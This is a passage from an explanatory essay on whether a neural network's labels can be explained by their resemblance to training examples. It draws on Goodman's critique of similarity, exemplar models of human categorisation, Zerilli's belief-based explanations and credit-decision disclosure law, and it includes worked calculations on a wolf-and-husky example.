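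This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every simplification. The gas law works because the forces it ignores make little difference at ordinary pressures. Explaining a label by resemblance leaves out which property the images share, and that property can determine how the network labels a husky in snow. This omission is harmless if someone only wants to find mislabelled training images, because they can look at the similar images and check their labels.

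Páez concludes, more radically, that researchers should stop arguing about the word "explanation" and aim for understanding. He treats understanding as an ability to use what one knows, for instance to work out what would happen if things were different. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student correctly says that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand the warming, because the student knows nothing about the greenhouse effect.

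Someone who knows only that a picture resembles wolves A and B is in much the same position. How much understanding is enough depends on the audience, so Páez would expect a scientist to need a detailed causal account, while a clinic might manage with a short decision tree.

One advantage of his standard is that experimenters can test it. He cites a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people tried to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Showing them what would have changed the advice helped with neither task. Showing them the system's rules helped them identify the factor but not predict new advice. By this standard, similar examples have had mixed results. In the baseball experiment, for instance, they improved people's predictions only slightly.

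### Goodman's objection

In his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar unless we specify in what respect.

Goodman argued that we can't explain similarity by saying that similar things have more properties in common. If every possible collection of things counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to that collection, then any two things in a world of n things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The miniature example has five images, including the new one, so any two share eight properties. By this count, the new image has as much in common with husky D as with wolf A.

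Counting only the important properties avoids this result, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may group the suitcases by colour and shape, while a pilot cares about their weight and a passenger cares about their destination.

Naming the respect in which two things are similar solves the problem, but it makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Two pictures that are similar in being snowy are just two snowy pictures. Goodman concludes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled" (quoted in Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993, *Respects for Similarity*).

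Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a version of this argument about human concepts in 1985, against the common assumption among psychologists that people group things together because the things are similar. They argued that the weight people give to each property changes with the task and the context, so someone still has to explain why particular properties counted. They saw similarity as at least as much a result of grouping things together as a cause of it. Medin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a raccoon and a snake as much more alike when the context was pets.

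### Does a network supply its own respect?

A trained network's weights are fixed, so a defender of resemblance can say that they determine the respects in which two inputs count as similar. Medin and colleagues consider this reply for human perception. If the perceptual system always compared things in the same way, "similar" could be shorthand for "similar as that system measures it". They add that Goodman would still be technically right, because the explanation would come from the system's constraints.

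For a network, the reply does remove some of the vagueness. In the miniature example, the weights break the tie between wolves A and B, and how they break it is a definite fact about this network.

However, a network does not fix a single measure of similarity. The closest training images depend on the layer and the moment in training, as the examples of the blue car and the network with two weights in a row showed, so someone still has to choose both, along with a formula.

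Even with a measure chosen, the explanation can become circular, because "similar" may mean only that the network treats the two images alike.

The solution is to find the shared property and test it by intervention. Researchers did this for sex in the network that recognises gorillas, but largely failed for age. Where they succeed, people can say "because both are male" without mentioning similarity, as Goodman predicted.

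Similarity to examples may still be the best summary in some cases. A network might add up thousands of small cues, each with a slight effect and none with a name. "Overall, it looks like these" would then be vague, but there might be no better short description, and the alternative would be a list of weights. Goodman showed that a description based on similarity is incomplete, but he did not show that a complete one would be short.

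### People as a comparison

Some psychologists think that people also classify things by comparing them with remembered cases. Exemplar theories hold that a person who knows about wolves has stored many particular wolves, not a definition. Robert Nosofsky's model, published in 1986 and based on earlier work by Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, is the standard version. Leaving out a term for bias towards one of the answers, it gives the probability that someone will call a new animal x a wolf as

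P(wolf) = Σ s(x, i) over remembered wolves / Σ s(x, i) over all remembered animals

where the similarity to remembered animal i is

s(x, i) = e^(−c × d), with d = Σₘ wₘ|xₘ − iₘ|

The distance d is the sum of the differences on each property m, each multiplied by the attention wₘ the person gives that property. The attention weights add up to 1, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nosofsky also allows straight-line distance. The model looks much like a kernel machine, with memories in place of training images.

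Suppose a person remembers the four miniature training images, c is 1, and the new animal is at (1, 1):

| Attention to snow / muzzle | Similarity to A, B, C, D | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.37, 1.00, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.37, 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0 / 1 | 1.00, 0.37, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same stored cases. Changing only the attention weights moves the answer from fairly confident to even odds, which illustrates Murphy and Medin's point. Even when a model relies entirely on stored cases, listing them doesn't explain its answer without the weights.

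People also seem to use knowledge that isn't in this model. In 1989, Lance Rips asked people about a round object whose size was halfway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They thought it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew the government fixes the size of coins.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared networks to people in a December 2018 interview with *Wired*. He said that people can't explain how they do most of the things they do, and that asking them to explain a decision, such as whom to hire, forces them to make up a story. He thought that networks were in a similar position and that regulators should judge them by their performance instead of demanding explanations.

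There is good evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the far-right pair much more often than the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost all of them denied that it could have mattered. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* accepts that many human explanations are fabrications of this kind, but adds that explaining things is also central to how people understand them.

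Hinton's comparison supports the modest conclusion that it is unfair to demand more insight from a network than from a person. It doesn't show that made-up explanations are acceptable from either. Courts and employers distrust people's accounts of themselves, so they ask for records, look for patterns across many decisions and let others challenge the reasons. Some of these checks are much easier with networks, because a tester can rearrange the input and run a classifier again without any memory of the first run, which is impossible with a shopper choosing stockings.

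### Explaining a network by its beliefs and aims

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that when networks take over decisions from people, explanations of those networks should often have the same form as the explanations people give of one another's actions. People explain actions by beliefs and desires, without mentioning neurons. For example, a council might explain a ban on tall buildings by saying that it wants to protect local parks and believes the ban will do so. Brain scans of the councillors would be far more detailed but would not help someone challenge the ban.

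Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to treat a chess computer as if it believed certain things about the board and wanted to win, because this predicts its moves with little effort. Zerilli requires only that the explanation be brief and that it predict the network's outputs much better than chance and at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. He doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs.

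By these standards, "it believes that snow indicates a wolf" is an excellent explanation of the wolf and husky classifier. It correctly predicts that a husky in snow will be labelled "wolf", and anyone can see from it that the label has no good basis. Zerilli's other main example is less successful. He suggests that a network's diagnosis of a malignant tumour can rest on its belief that the tumour looks like others it believes to be malignant. This explanation also cites a belief, but it fails his own second requirement because it doesn't predict how the network will label the next tumour unless the doctor knows in what respect the tumours look alike.

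He is also too optimistic about how easily short explanations predict complex systems. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in a 2018 study that two facts, a person's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as a tool that uses 137 variables to assess offenders. He cites the study as showing that the two facts are enough to predict the tool's output, but two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people.

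Another objection is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while citing a factor the model doesn't use. Zerilli imagines a risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race, and an explanation that cites race because race is correlated with both. He accepts that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would be valuable if it predicted the scores. It might indeed help someone find unfair patterns across a population, but it gives the wrong answer to a person who wants to know whether a different criminal history would have changed their score.

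Zerilli accepts that some situations call for deeper explanations, including malfunctions and correlations that nobody can interpret. He mentions a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively. Nobody could have judged the system's advice without knowing about this treatment.

### Reasons and causes

The disagreement about beliefs and aims arises partly because the word "reason" has two meanings. A reason can be a fact that counts in favour of a conclusion, whether or not anyone noticed it. It can also be whatever made someone reach the conclusion. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason.

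Similarly, the causes of a label can differ from good reasons for it. In the miniature example, most of the score for "wolf" came from the snow, which is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. The pointed muzzle was only a minor cause, though it was a fairly good reason.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to bring the two together by treating each neuron as a reason that speaks for or against statements such as "this picture shows a 3". They begin with a set of pictures and give each one a probability. To see what a neuron speaks for, they multiply each picture's probability by e raised to the neuron's activity on that picture, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The strength of the reason is then

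strength = ½ × log(odds of the statement afterwards / odds before)

In the miniature example, the four training images start with equal probabilities, so the odds of "wolf" are 1. The snow numbers are 2 and 1 for the wolves and −1 and −2 for the huskies. The new odds are (e² + e) / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), which equals e³, so snow counts toward "wolf" with a strength of 1.5. The same calculation gives the muzzle a strength of 0.5.

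One advantage is that reasons add up like forces, so the method can describe groups of neurons as well as single ones, and one neuron can be a reason for several things at once. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network that identifies handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in a late layer that were the strongest reasons against it, and pushed their activity hard in the opposite direction from normal. For every digit except 1, the network then never gave the correct label. When they tried to make the network output a chosen digit instead, they succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits. This is more impressive because only one label counts as a success, rather than any of the nine wrong ones.

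Success at removing a label is weak evidence by itself, because these pushes were large and the gorilla study showed that a large enough push in any direction can change an output. The formula also leaves out what the rest of the network does with a neuron. It uses the neuron's activity and the pictures' correct labels, so a neuron with the same activity as the snow number would get a strength of 1.5 even if all its outgoing weights were zero.

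Such a neuron would be evidence about the animal, as a thermometer reading is evidence that it is cold outside, but it would not cause the label.

### When resemblance justifies a label

Resemblance to known wolves is often good evidence that the label "wolf" is correct, regardless of how the network reached it. People identify birds and mushrooms by comparing them with known examples, and doctors cite similar cases in support of a treatment.

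Goodman denied that resemblance alone can justify any prediction. If a few points on a graph lie in a straight line, the next point might continue the line, but wherever it falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points. The future will therefore resemble the past in some respect, and the difficulty is knowing in which respect.

Goodman's most famous example uses an invented colour, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but people expect the next one to be green. Quine (1969) explained this intuition by similarity, since green emeralds form a kind and grue ones don't, although he doubted the scientific standing of a general notion of similarity. He suggested that natural selection had given people a sense of similarity suited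 to their world.

Training does something comparable for a network, but only for the pictures it was trained on. It favours whatever properties predicted the labels of those pictures. Resemblance based on these properties is good evidence for a new picture's label as long as they still predict the label in the setting the new picture came from.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90% of wolves and 10% of huskies appear in snow, so that snow is nine times as likely behind a wolf:

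| Where the picture comes from | Huskies in snow | Wolves per husky | Probability that an animal in snow is a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection like the training set | 10% | 1 | 90% |
| Photographs of sled dogs and wolves | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Town where wolves are rare | 10% | 1 in 99 | 8% |

The picture and its resemblance to the training images could be identical in all three rows. Whether the resemblance justifies the label depends on facts that neither the picture nor the similar examples contain.

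Saying how two pictures are alike matters less when they are alike in nearly everything. If the new photograph is the next frame of a video that someone has already labelled correctly, the animal is almost certainly the same, and it hardly matters whether the network used the muzzle or the snow. A single training image is also most likely to have caused the label in such cases. The exception is a picture that somebody has altered to deceive the network, which may still look like a wolf to everyone and yet get the wrong label.

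A good track record can justify a label without any explanation. If a network has been right on 99% of a large and suitable test, that is a strong reason to believe its next label, and showing three similar training images of wolves may add little. Such examples are more useful for finding reasons to doubt a label. Someone who sees that all three wolves are standing in snow, and that the new image shows a dog-sized animal at a ski resort, has a reason to check the label.

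### "You resemble past defaulters"

Lending is a useful test because the law in many places requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. A lender whose network turns down an applicant might write that the applicant resembles past customers who failed to repay.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. "You resemble past defaulters" would almost certainly fail this requirement too, since it also leaves out what in the application counted against them.

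A lender could comply by saying how the applicant resembles past defaulters, for example in having missed several recent payments. But then "you missed several recent payments" would do just as well, and the letter would not need to mention past customers.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose the factors on which an applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The average can be that of all applicants or of those who only just passed, among others. This choice of baseline can change which factor comes first, as with snow and muzzles. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, so giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would break the rule. The lender doesn't have to show that the reasons were good ones, or explain why missed payments predict default, so the duty is much closer to faithful explanation than to justification.

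The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty comes from the act and the regulation themselves.

European Union rules give people a right to information about how others use their data. The EU Court of Justice applied this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that the explanation could cover how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

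A statement about past defaulters wouldn't meet this standard either, because the applicant couldn't learn from it which of her data mattered or what would have changed the outcome. A list of weights would fail for the opposite reason. The court is essentially suggesting changing the input while holding the weights fixed.

Showing the applicant similar customers' financial records would also disclose those customers' personal data. The court held that when a company believes an explanation would reveal other people's protected data or its own trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Showing a photograph of wolf A doesn't raise this problem, so explanations by example may be easiest to provide where they matter least.
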